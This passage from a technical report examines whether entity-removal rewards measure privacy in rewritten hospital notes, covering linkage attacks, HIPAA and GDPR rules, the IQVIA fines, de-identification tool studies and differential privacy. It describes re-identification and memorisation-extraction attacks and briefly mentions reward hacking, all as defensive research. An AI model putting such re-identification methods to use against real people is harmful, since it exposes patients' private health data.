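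One reply is that some disagreement comes from incomplete descriptions. Nissenbaum reports survey evidence that people interpret a practice differently when its description omits one of the five parameters. For the disputes that remain, she proposes comparing the interests of everyone affected, then wider ethical and political values, and finally the purposes of the setting. In healthcare, for example, patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. These comparisons give people a way to argue about a norm but don't guarantee agreement.

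Another reply is to take labels from written rules. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists benchmarks based on court rulings and on HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law. Gupta and colleagues wrote decision rules for each task, and human reviewers agreed with 86.5% of the resulting labels about what was appropriate. In *CI-Work* (2026), office workers who had received privacy training agreed with 82.5% to 95% of a model's labels. Agreement therefore seems higher where an institution has clear rules, as most hospitals do, although people can agree on a rule that treats patients badly.

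Disagreement is a good reason to be careful with these labels, but it doesn't justify counting entities instead. An entity-removal reward also enforces a norm, that nobody should ever receive a name, place or date from the source text. Hardly anyone would defend that norm for a referral letter.

### Appropriate disclosures can still identify someone

Even if everyone agreed on the norms, following them wouldn't prevent linkage attacks. Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person who confessed to him admitted to murder. Later, a guest says he was the first person to confess to the priest. Neither remark identifies the murderer on its own, but anyone who hears both knows it is the guest.

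The same thing can happen with medical notes. Suppose the hospital sends the falls clinic the sentence about Marta Lind's blood thinner. It later gives university researchers a note that leaves out her name and town but keeps the date she started the drug and mentions that she drinks heavily. Each disclosure may be appropriate for its recipient. But if a secretary from the clinic later joins the research project, the shared date could reveal that the heavy drinker is Marta Lind.

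A disclosure can also be inappropriate when it carries no risk of identification, and an anonymity set can't measure the harm it does. If Marta Lind asks her doctor not to tell her son about a diagnosis and the doctor tells him anyway, the doctor has violated her privacy, even though her son already knew who she was.

A reward for contextual judgement doesn't replace a measure of identification risk. *Need to Know* acknowledges that its reward is weak against inference and against linking several requests from the same person. A separate language model reviewed the rewrites and flagged 40% of the trained model's and 35% of Presidio's for combinations of details that might re-identify someone.

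## Do health-privacy rules accept the removal of listed identifiers?

US law accepts the removal of listed identifiers under certain conditions. A hospital that removes 18 listed types of identifier from its records may share what is left without asking its patients. This is probably the best argument for an entity-removal reward, because the reward trains a model to do much the same thing. The test in European law is whether someone could reasonably identify the people in the data, and there is no list of identifiers to remove.

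### The two routes in US law

HIPAA protects health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to do so. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to take information out of that protection.

One method, called Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 types of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. Most are direct identifiers, such as names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and fingerprints. The last is a catch-all for "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". Even then, the data don't qualify as de-identified if the hospital actually knows that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

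Safe Harbor treats age, place and date as quasi-identifiers and limits how precise they can be:

- **Age:** Ages up to 89 can stay. Higher ages become "90 or older".
- **Place:** Anything smaller than a state has to go. The exception is the first three digits of a ZIP code, which can stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people.
- **Date:** Only the year can stay for dates directly related to the patient, such as birth, admission and discharge.

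These limits greatly reduce the number of people who can be singled out. HHS cites estimates that full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half of US residents, while birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%.

Suppose that Norvik were a US town. Safe Harbor would then treat the details in Marta Lind's hospital note as follows.

| Detail in the note | What can stay |
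| --- | --- |
| Marta Lind | Nothing |
| 81 | 81 |
| Norvik | The state |
| Norvik General | Nothing, since the name gives away the town |
| 3 March 2026 | 2026 |
| A fall | A fall |

A compliant rewrite would be "An 81-year-old was admitted in 2026 after a fall." At the admission rates assumed earlier for Norvik, about 390 admissions a year would fit this description in a state of a million people, and about 8 would in an area of just over 20,000.

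Safe Harbor is stricter than the entity reward on places and dates. The paraphrase that got the maximum entity score would fail Safe Harbor because it includes "first week of March", and the rule requires removing every part of a date except the year, however it is worded. The phrase "ferry town of 4,000" is also a problem, because a recognisable description of a town is hard to distinguish from its name.

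But the rule is more lenient about age, and it doesn't account for what the recipient already knows. Researchers often know which hospital supplied their data. If they know the compliant note came from Norvik General, and nearly all of its patients live in Norvik, only one or two admissions a year fit the note.

The actual-knowledge condition covers some identifying details that the list omits. Hospital staff who live in Norvik would recognise "a retired choir conductor whose son captains the ferry", so the hospital could hardly release that phrase under Safe Harbor. HHS gives "President of the local university" as an example of a value that may be too risky to release.

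The other route, Expert Determination, relies on a risk assessment instead of a list. Someone with statistical expertise must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, even by combining the data with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis.

HHS sets no numerical limit on this risk, because the same data can be safe in one setting and risky in another. It suggests that experts ask whether a detail stays the same over time, how well it distinguishes people, and whether it appears in sources that name them. A blood glucose reading changes and rarely appears next to a name outside healthcare, while a birth date never changes and is often in public records. The price of those records also matters, and HHS notes that voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin,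 so the same health data might be riskier in North Carolina.

An expert who reviewed Marta Lind's note might replace her age with "80 to 84" because Norvik is small, although Safe Harbor allows "81". Some experts also put a time limit on their approval, since attackers get better tools and more data.

### How well can software remove the identifiers?

Modern tools find most of the identifiers on the Safe Harbor list. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested a toolkit that runs on a single workstation. When set to remove everything that any of its detectors marked, it missed 10 of 889 identifiers in a set of nursing notes. It found 95.3% of the identifiers in a set of hospital discharge summaries, in which Burkin had replaced earlier redactions with invented details.

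The toolkit also removed a lot of harmless text. Only about 54% of the passages it marked in the nursing notes contained an identifier. Having the language model check its own findings made things worse, because it raised precision by about 3 points but discarded about a quarter of the real identifiers.

The tests followed Safe Harbor's definitions, so a detector lost precision if it marked an age under 90. It could get a perfect score and still leave "81" in Marta Lind's note.

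The strongest evidence that removal protects people comes from Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026). In *The Text Beside the Image*, they ran 13 detectors over hospital letters, court judgments, emails, news and other genres, and replaced every name that any detector marked. In 400 German discharge letters, only one of 2,800 mentions of a person remained. In a blog post with the same title, Maier (2026) concludes that with enough detectors, pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe".

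Maier and colleagues also attacked the results, in one case using the words around a name to work out who a document was about. This attack ranked the right person first 72% of the time on the original emails and 0.9% of the time after replacement, or 3.9% for an attacker trained on labelled examples. Random guessing would succeed about 0.03% of the time.

Finding nearly every name was important to this result. When Maier and colleagues replaced only the names that at least two detectors had marked, the number of names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack's success rate rose from 0.9% to 5.1%. This is good evidence that entity removal gives some protection. Names left in a text make it much easier to link, and better detection reduces that risk.

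However, the evidence for the hospital letters is weaker. Before any replacement, the same attack ranked the right person first for only 2.7% of queries, so removal had little to prevent. Most of the people appeared in only one letter, and discharge letters all use similar language. The researchers had also inserted the names into letters that were already de-identified. They left dates in place and didn't count them as leaks, although they acknowledge that dates can help identify people. Even so, 9.5% of letters still contained at least one identifier of a type they had tried to replace.

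In another attack, a language model was given a passage with one person's name replaced and had to pick the real name from ten candidates. On court judgments, it was right 11% of the time when the replacement was a realistic false name, which is close to chance, and 34% of the time when it was a label such as [PERSON]. Maier and colleagues think the model had memorised some of the public cases and that a false name interfered with its recall. On the hospital letters, which are not widely available, it did about as well as chance with either replacement. An entity-removal reward would give the same score whether the name was replaced with a false name or a label.

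Replacing identifiers can also preserve more medical content than deleting them. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) describes a Stanford tool that shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. If Marta Lind started a blood thinner on 12 January and fell on 3 March, a ten-day shift would give 22 January and 13 March. Researchers could still see that she fell 50 days after starting the drug. But someone who knew both real dates could search for that gap, especially if her file contained other dates to compare.

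### Identifiers that only the hospital recognises

Detectors often miss local names and abbreviations. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 100 notes about children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital. Human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes, and the models had to mask the 18 types of identifier on the Safe Harbor list.

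The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, masked 96% of the identifiers. Of the 211 it missed, 61 were specific to the hospital, such as the abbreviation "TCH" and building names. When Palacios and colleagues added four local categories to the prompt, including pager numbers and hospital abbreviations, local misses fell from 61 to 13, so the model could find most of these identifiers but the original prompt hadn't listed them.

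The human annotators also missed some identifiers. Across the notes, the models masked 414 items that weren't in the human annotations, and the standard scoring counted these as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all to be real identifiers. When the researchers corrected the ten notes with the most disagreement, the number of identifiers rose from 1,531 to 1,758, so the original annotations had omitted at least 13%. The share is probably lower in the other notes, which had less disagreement. But anyone who tests a detector against incomplete annotations will overestimate how much it finds.

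Detectors also tend to do worse on notes from hospitals they weren't trained on. The detector that Posada and colleagues trained on Stanford notes found 88% of identifiers in other Stanford notes, but 77% in notes from another institution. For hospital names, recall fell from 79% to 39%. This scoring was strict about categories and boundaries. When scored only on the share of identifying characters it marked, the detector reached 99% at Stanford and 95% at the other institution.

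A hospital's name can greatly help an attacker identify patients. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of Washington State discharge data that included the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no patient names or addresses. An attacker could use news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

### Why the findings differ

These studies seem to disagree partly because they tested different attackers. The main attacks in the Erlangen study used the released text, labelled examples or a public list of common names. Nobody searched the web or knew anything about a patient's life. The Washington attack relied on news stories about people who had been in hospital. The AgentDoxx attackers had web search and could still identify most of their preselected targets after entity masking.

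The studies also defined failure differently. Palacios and colleagues counted every "TCH" left in a note as a failure, whether or not it could help anyone find a child, and they didn't try to identify any patients. Maier and colleagues counted a failure in their linkage test only when an attack ranked the right person first. The same note can therefore count as a failure under the Texas definition but not under the Erlangen one.

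Marta Lind's compliant note would probably pass both, since it contains no listed identifier and little text to link. The note would still be risky if a neighbour learned that it came from Norvik General. None of these studies tested an attacker with that kind of knowledge.

### What European law asks

Under the EU's GDPR, removing a fixed list of details doesn't make data anonymous. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, describes three questions that Italy's regulator recently used to decide whether health data were anonymous. Each applies to an earlier version of Marta Lind's records:

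- **Singling out:** Can someone isolate one person in the group? The paraphrased note probably fails, since there is an 89% chance that no other Norvik resident fits it.
- **Linkability:** Can someone connect the record to other data about the same person? The letter to the falls clinic and the note for researchers fail, because they share the date she started her blood thinner.
- **Inference:** Can someone deduce something new about a person? The three notes about women in their eighties fail, because they all record a fall.

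Data that fail any of these tests are still personal data, according to Hennis.

The answer can depend on who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025, an EU agency that deals with failing banks had sent the consulting firm Deloitte coded comments from shareholders and creditors. The agency kept the information linking the codes to names. Hennis reports that Italy's regulator reads the judgment to mean that coded data need not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone.

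On this reading, a note about Marta Lind could be personal data for the hospital, which can look up her code, but anonymous for a company that can't. A reward computed only from the text would give the note the same score for both.

### The IQVIA decision

The Italian regulator, the Garante, applied these ideas in its decision *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026*. The decision concerned IQVIA, a health-data company that held records on about a million patients of 800 family doctors. *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) reports that IQVIA paid for software that extracted the records from the doctors' computers, and that the doctors got their practice software free in return. IQVIA used the database for studies that drug companies requested, and gave the companies only aggregated results.

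IQVIA argued that the data were anonymous because each patient had a code instead of a name. The Garante disagreed and fined the company €7 million. The main reason, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), was that the code stayed the same over time and so connected all of a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and tests. Together with birth year, sex and location, these linked records made it possible to single out patients and potentially identify them by reasonable means.

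IQVIA had also commissioned two assessments that rated the risk as low, one based on k-anonymity. Hennis reports that the Garante rejected this argument because k-anonymity considers only some attributes, so someone might still single out a patient using the others. The 3-anonymous hospital table described earlier had the same weakness.

The *SRB* judgment didn't help IQVIA either. The Garante held that the company had designed the whole system and was responsible for the data from the moment of collection, so it couldn't claim to be an outside recipient that saw only anonymous records.

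The most basic failure was that the software didn't remove the names, tax codes and addresses doctors had typed into their free-text notes. As a result, the database directly identified about 3,370 patients and included health information about 3,080 of them. Better entity removal would have prevented much of this, but it wouldn't have changed the finding about the codes.

The Garante gave IQVIA 120 days to comply if it wants to keep using the data. One option is for the doctors to anonymise the records themselves, under safeguards the Garante specified. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal.

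France's data protection regulator fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million in May 2026, according to ActuIA's *The CNIL Fines IQVIA €5 Million* (2026). The case involved two databases with coded records on tens of millions of people.

US law is more permissive about codes. HIPAA lets a hospital attach a code to each de-identified record, as long as the hospital doesn't derive the code from information about the patient or reveal how to reverse it. A database with a random code for each patient might therefore satisfy Safe Harbor and still count as personal data in Italy.

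### What legal compliance means for a reward

Suppose a hospital trains a model with an entity-removal reward, uses the model to rewrite its notes, and confirms that the resulting dataset meets Safe Harbor. The hospital can then share that dataset under US law. But meeting Safe Harbor doesn't show that the reward measures privacy, or that the model's next batch of notes will also comply.

One reason is that the reward gives partial credit. Removing three of the four entities in Marta Lind's note raises its score from −1 to −0.25, even if the remaining entity is her name. Under Safe Harbor, a note that still contains her name fails, whatever else was removed. Average scores can hide such failures. In IQVIA's database, about 99.7% of patients had no direct identifiers in their records, but the rest were thousands of people.

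The reward also scores each output separately, while the risk can come from combining outputs. HHS describes an expert who prepares two versions of a dataset, one with precise locations and broad age ranges and the other with broad locations and precise ages. Either might be safe by itself, but the expert has to make sure nobody can merge them. A model could get a perfect score on two notes about Marta Lind that together identify her.

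Training also changes what remains in the text. The 0.04% estimate that HHS cites is for one fixed combination of details in the general population, so it doesn't cover notes from a model that has learned to keep whatever its detector misses. The hospital would have to check the model's outputs and recheck them after further training.

Finally, a reward doesn't include the human judgements that both US routes require. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital has to consider what it actually knows about the remaining details. Under Expert Determination, an expert has to assess what a particular recipient could do with them. A hospital could use an entity-removal model for a first draft and leave those judgements to its staff, as long as they don't treat a high score as proof that the draft is safe.

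## What does differential privacy guarantee, and can a reward measure it?

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a procedure's output can reveal about one person's data. The limit holds whatever a reader already knows, so DP, unlike k-anonymity, doesn't require anyone to choose in advance which details are identifying. A reward that scores one output can't measure DP, because DP describes how a procedure behaves across different inputs.

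### The definition

Suppose Norvik General wants to publish how many patients it admitted after a fall in March. Let D be its records with Marta Lind's included, and D′ the same records without hers. Two datasets that differ by one such unit are neighbours. A procedure M that uses some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours in either order and every set of outputs O,

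Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

If δ is zero, adding or removing her record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε.

The hospital can achieve this by adding random noise to the count. Her record changes the true count by at most one. If the noise makes each further step away from the true count e^ε times less likely, no published number can be more than e^ε times as likely with her record as without it. At ε = 1, the published number would equal the true count about 46% of the time and be within two of it about 93% of the time.

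The number δ allows for a chance of failure and has to be very small, because publishing the full record of one patient chosen at random from N would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N.

### What ε does to the odds

When δ is zero, seeing the output can multiply a reader's odds that a particular record is in the data by at most e^ε. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that Marta Lind's record is in the data, or odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 1, the odds can rise by a factor of 2.7, to about 0.3 to 1, or a 23% chance. At ε = 8, they can rise by a factor of nearly 3,000, to 331 to 1.

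| ε | Odds can rise by a factor of | A 10% belief can rise to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn less. But at ε = 8 the guarantee by itself rules out very little. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) trained models at ε = 8 in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* and noted that Apple and Google had deployed systems with similar values.

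The meaning of ε also depends on the unit it protects. Neighbouring datasets can differ by one record, one document or all of one user's data. A guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for k records, so if the hospital protects each of Marta Lind's eight notes at ε = 1, the guarantee for all eight together is only ε = 8. The hospital could instead define neighbouring datasets as differing in all of one patient's notes, but it would then need more noise for the same ε.

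### Why a single output has no ε

Suppose two procedures rewrite hospital notes, and any two source notes count as neighbours. The first ignores its input and always prints the sentence s, "A patient was admitted after a fall." The second copies its input, which in this case is s, so both print the same sentence.

The first prints s with probability 1 whatever the input, so it has ε = 0. The second prints s with probability 1 for this input and probability 0 for any other. To satisfy the definition, it would need

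1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

No finite ε makes this true for any δ below 1. So the same output can come from a procedure with perfect privacy or from one with none. A score computed from the output is the same in both cases, so it can't measure ε. Comparing the output with the source text doesn't help, because the source is also the same. Replacing the detector with a strong attacker model doesn't help either if the attacker reads only the text.

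One version of DP, called ex-post DP, assigns a privacy loss to each output. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) uses it for one of its methods. But the loss still depends on how likely the procedure was to produce that output from other inputs. For the sentence s, the loss is zero under the first procedure and infinite under the second.

A reward with access to the model's probabilities could measure part of this. Suppose a model produces a certain rewrite with probability 2% from Marta Lind's note and 0.1% from another patient's. The ratio is 20, so the loss for that rewrite and that pair of notes is ln 20, or about 3. But ε has to cover the largest loss across all possible notes and outputs, and a sample may not include it.

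### How an entity-removal reward can raise ε

*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that later processing of a differentially private output cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. This holds only if the later steps don't use the private data again. An entity-removal reward does use the data again, because it compares the output with the source text.

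Suppose a procedure tosses a coin to replace a patient's town with Norvik or Sandvik. The result doesn't depend on where the patient lives, so ε = 0. Now suppose the procedure writes ten versions, and an entity-removal reward is used to select one that doesn't repeat the true town. The true town will appear only if all ten coin tosses produce it, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

Anyone who thought the two towns equally likely and then sees "Sandvik" can now be 99.9% sure that the patient comes from Norvik. The average score for the town has improved from −0.5 to about −0.001, while ε has risen from 0 to ln 1,023, about 6.9. Training a model on the reward would have the same effect, because the model would learn to name the other town.

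If there were hundreds of possible towns, ruling one out would tell a reader very little, so the practical harm would be much smaller. But the example shows that the entity score can improve while ε gets worse.

### Private training

Developers can apply DP when they train a model on private data. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of examples to reduce its errors. The standard private method, DP-SGD, calculates the change that each example would cause by itself, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total before updating the model. Developers also calculate the total privacy loss over all the updates.

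Differentially private training protects people whose data is in the training set, but not someone whose note is later included in the finished model's prompt. The model can still copy Marta Lind's name from its prompt.

Training a whole model with differential privacy makes it much less useful. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained privately from the start, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in nine billion. The paper rates it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The model scored 52% on a test of easy science questions, compared with 71% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and 51% for the older GPT-2. On a test of factual knowledge, the three models scored 11%, 40% and 6%, respectively.

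The benefit was that the researchers found no memorised text. They took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never reproduced them, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model sometimes did.

VaultGemma's ε applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. For seven copies of one sequence, the combined ε could be as high as 14.

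A hospital could instead take an ordinary model and use DP only while fine-tuning it on patient notes. This takes much less compute, but the model may already have memorised personal details in its earlier training, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase them. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse for reasons unrelated to privacy. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), a small Qwen model's score on clinical knowledge fell from 57.4% to 26.8% after fine-tuning on medical text. Most of the model's decline came from the fine-tuning itself, and DP added to it.

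The same issue arises if a hospital trains a rewriting model on real notes with an entity-removal reward. The notes affect the rewards, which affect the model's parameters. A good score for the outputs doesn't measure what the model has retained from the notes.

### Scrubbing compared with private training

Lukas and colleagues compared differentially private training with scrubbing, which means masking detected personal details before training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and then attacked them. The models are very old, but the comparison still shows how the two protections differ.

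| Attack | No protection | DP, ε = 8 | Scrubbed | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of personal details extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Masked detail guessed from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing nearly eliminated leaks of personal details, but an attacker could still often tell whether a sentence had been in the training data. Differential privacy made that attack no better than guessing, but some personal details still leaked. The two protections therefore partly complement each other, although the models trained with both predicted new text less well.

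The zeros reported for scrubbing probably overstate how well it worked. Lukas and colleagues used the same detector to mask the training data and to count the leaks, so a name that the detector missed could stay in the data, leak from the model and go uncounted. They acknowledge that their figures are lower bounds for this reason. An entity-removal reward has the same weakness when the same detector is used for both training and evaluation.

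### A clean output can come from a model that remembers

A model may have memorized personal details that it doesn't reveal in ordinary use, and later training can make it reveal them. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested this with email addresses from Enron, a company whose internal emails US regulators had published. They trained three models on 1,052 questions about facts such as a person's birthday, rewarding correct answers. The training data contained no email addresses.

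They then asked for the addresses of 200 Enron employees, leaving out any address that followed an obvious pattern from the person's name.

| Model | Addresses recalled before | Addresses recalled after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37% |

The models were recalling the addresses rather than inventing plausible ones. Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked for the addresses of 100 fictional employees, and recall of those invented addresses stayed at zero throughout training. When they asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to list any addresses it had memorized, the share of real ones was 82% before and after training. Its refusal rate didn't change either, so a developer who checked only refusals and general ability would have missed the problem.

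The evidence covers one collection of emails and one type of detail. The table also shows each model's best checkpoint, a saved version from partway through training, so a typical checkpoint may leak less. Zhang and Mireshghallah didn't test entity-removal rewards, which might suppress memorised details or make them easier to extract. But the result is a good reason not to judge what a model has memorised by how clean its outputs look.

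Differentially private training would limit this kind of leak. If a model has a certain ε for its original training data, later training on unrelated public facts can't increase that ε.

### Private generation

DP can also apply when a model writes text from private records in its prompt. This is closer to the hospital's problem because it protects people in the source text. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) describes one such method, DP-Fusion, which runs a model with and without the sensitive parts of its prompt and blends the two sets of probabilities.

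Suppose a model would write "Norvik" next with probability 90% if the town's name is in its input, and 1% if it isn't. To keep a blend of these two predictions within a factor of e of the 1%, the prediction made with the name can get only about 2% of the weight. The blended model then writes "Norvik" less than 3% of the time. Blending has almost no effect on ordinary words that both versions predict about equally well.

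However, the detector still has to mark which parts of the prompt are sensitive. If it doesn't mark "a retired choir conductor", both versions of the model receive that phrase as input, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The other difficulty is length, because every token adds to the privacy loss. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) tests a simple method for medical question answering that sometimes replaces the model's preferred token with another of its top K candidates. The method keeps the preferred token with probability

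e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

With K = 20 and ε = 1, one of the settings tested, the model keeps its preferred token only 12.5% of the time. To keep it 90% of the time, ε would have to be about 5.1 per token, giving a 100-token answer a total ε of up to 514. This bound assumes that the list of candidates doesn't depend on the private text, but in practice it may.

A more efficient approach uses the privacy budget only where the private and public predictions differ. *SynBench* (2025) tried one such method on patients' comments about psychiatric drugs. None of the published settings produced coherent text. With settings that did, about 90% of tokens came from the private model, and the privacy budget ran out before the method had generated enough text to represent the dataset. *SynBench* concluded that private generation is suitable only for producing datasets much smaller than the original.

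By contrast, a privately fine-tuned model can generate any amount of text without further privacy loss for its training data, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains. That makes fine-tuning better suited to producing a large artificial dataset, but not to rewriting one patient's note, which has to stay close to its source. *DP-MIND* (2026) notes that earlier methods for private generation don't handle very long inputs well, which matters because a patient's full file can be long.

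### Noisy rewriting

Another approach adds noise while rewriting each text separately. It usually aims for local DP, in which every possible text is a neighbour of every other. If 90% of the rewrites of notes about falls mention a fall, then at a total ε of 1, at least 33% of the rewrites of restaurant reviews must mention one too. A rewrite with a small ε for the whole text therefore can't reliably preserve what the text is about.

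Published methods therefore use much larger values of ε. Li and colleagues compared six of these methods, and one of their examples is a review whose writer asked the company not to share their name or email address. At ε = 10, one method returned nothing and another returned "I am being used by Asos." At ε = 1,000, one method returned the review almost word for word, while another returned unrelated text about politics.

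The results differ so much partly because ε covers a whole sentence in some methods and a single token in others. Rewriting n tokens at ε each gives a total of up to nε, which is 20,000 for a 20-token sentence at ε = 1,000 per token.

To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues gave a language model a rewritten text and two possible sources, and asked which one it came from. If the model is right with probability p, this implies a privacy loss of at least

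ln(p / (1 − p))

Guessing gives 0, and 90% accuracy gives 2.2. Two methods that add noise to a representation of the whole sentence stayed near 0, even with a stated ε of 1,000 or more, but their outputs were much less useful. The other four methods left the source much easier to identify. One of them, DP-MLM, also did little to hide who had written the Yelp reviews in the test by Shi and colleagues.

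Rewriting every word is particularly dangerous in medicine. *DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DP-MLM changed "methadone" to "meth" and "54-year-old" to "young" in an invented patient file. The paper's method uses a trained detector to mark indirect identifiers, such as details about family, lifestyle and personal circumstances, and rewrites only those.

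They tested this on hospital admission notes with direct identifiers already removed. They trained an attacker model to match patient descriptions, written by another language model from the original notes, to the right patient. They then tested it on descriptions of the rewritten notes. The table shows its accuracy and a score for how well a separate model could predict medical procedures from the notes.

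| Notes | Right patient among 50 | Right patient among 500 | Procedure prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct identifiers removed | 99.6% | 99.3% | 80.1 |
| All words rewritten with DP-MLM | 26.8% | 10.0% | 66.9 |
| Only indirect identifiers rewritten | 26.0% | 8.0% | 80.1 |

Targeting indirect identifiers worked well. Rewriting a small part of each note protected patients about as well as rewriting all of it, and the notes remained as useful for predicting procedures.

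But the protection doesn't come from a strong DP guarantee. The ε was 25 for each token, and e^25 is about 72 billion, so even a one-in-a-billion suspicion could rise to almost 99%. The guarantee also covers only the tokens that are rewritten. The method copies everything else unchanged, so if the detector misses one identifier, the whole note has no finite ε. The detector found 94% of indirect identifiers overall but only 37% of those about personal circumstances.

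The attack results are also specific to that attacker. Baroud and colleagues report that their approach works less well against someone who has the full original texts. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2025) found that dataset size affects measurements of both privacy and usefulness, so results from 50 patients may not hold for a million notes.

Rewriting only the indirect identifiers can also introduce medical errors. In the example file, a 30-year history of smoking a pack a day became 50 months of alcohol, which would badly mislead a doctor.

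### Privacy for the people who train the reward

Some recent work applies DP to rewards themselves, but the guarantee protects different people from those a privacy reward is meant to protect. Many rewards come from a reward model, which learns from records of people's choices between two responses to a prompt. The guarantee covers the people in these records, which can be sensitive. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease.

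Earlier methods often protected only the choice between the two responses in a record. Cho and Sun protect the whole record, including the prompt and both responses. They apply DP while training the reward model. Later steps use only the finished reward model, so they cause no further privacy loss for those records.

Jain and colleagues apply DP at a later stage. Their system generates several responses, adds noise to each reward score and returns the response with the highest noisy score. The noise makes it hard to tell whether a particular comparison was in the reward model's training data. It can also reduce reward hacking, because the system no longer always picks the response that benefits most from the reward model's errors.

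Neither method protects Marta Lind when her note is the source text. A model that copied every note word for word would satisfy both guarantees, because its output wouldn't depend on the preference data. If the comparisons had included her note, the methods would limit what the reward model revealed about it but wouldn't stop a model from repeating the note when it appeared in a prompt.

### Shared secrets and general patterns

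Even a small ε for the right dataset doesn't cover everything people mean by privacy. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* argues that DP suits data with clear boundaries, such as a table with one row per person, better than it suits language. People write about each other, so one person's secret can appear in many people's texts. In one of the paper's examples, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie. Even if all of Alice's messages were deleted, Bob's messages would still mention the divorce.

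The same happens in hospital records. Suppose Marta Lind has dementia, and her son's medical file says that he is exhausted from caring for a mother with dementia. Patient-level DP limits what a model can reveal from her own file, but her diagnosis is also in her son's. If it appears in three patients' files, the guarantee for all three together is 3ε. The number of files to protect together, k, is hard to set in advance because nobody knows how many mention her.

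Lukas and colleagues describe this as the difference between who contributed the data and whom the data is about. DP hides who contributed it. In practice, DP often also helps hide whom the data is about, since a sensitive fact tends to come from only a few contributors. In their experiments, details that appeared more often in the training data leaked more often. Details that appeared only once sometimes leaked from models trained without DP, but never from models trained with it.

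Like NIST's test for inferences, DP permits conclusions that don't depend on a person's own data. Suppose a differentially private count shows that about 48 of the 50 residents of Norvik's nursing home caught norovirus. Anyone who knows that Marta Lind lives there can be about 96% sure that she caught it, and the count would have been almost the same without her record. She might reasonably object, but if DP prevented such conclusions, nobody could use the data to discover the outbreak.

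### What an audit can establish

A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε, but software can contain mistakes that break the guarantee. According to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), a privacy audit is meant to check whether an implementation meets its stated guarantee. Auditors typically insert invented records, called canaries, into some training sets and leave them out of others. An attacker then tries to tell which canaries the model trained on.

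DP limits how well any attacker can do this. If the attacker correctly flags a share TPR of the included canaries and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others, then

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the attacker flags 40% of the included canaries and 5% of the excluded ones, and δ is negligible. Then ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. If the test was large enough to rule out luck, this result would disprove a developer's claim that ε = 1. It would be consistent with a claim that ε = 4 but wouldn't prove it.

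The gap between an audit and a proof can be large. For models with a proven ε of 4, *UniAud* (2025) cites audits that established about 1.3 when the attacker saw only the model's outputs, and about 2.2 when the attacker could also observe training. The proof may overestimate the privacy loss, as proofs often do, or the attacks may have been too weak to reveal all of it.

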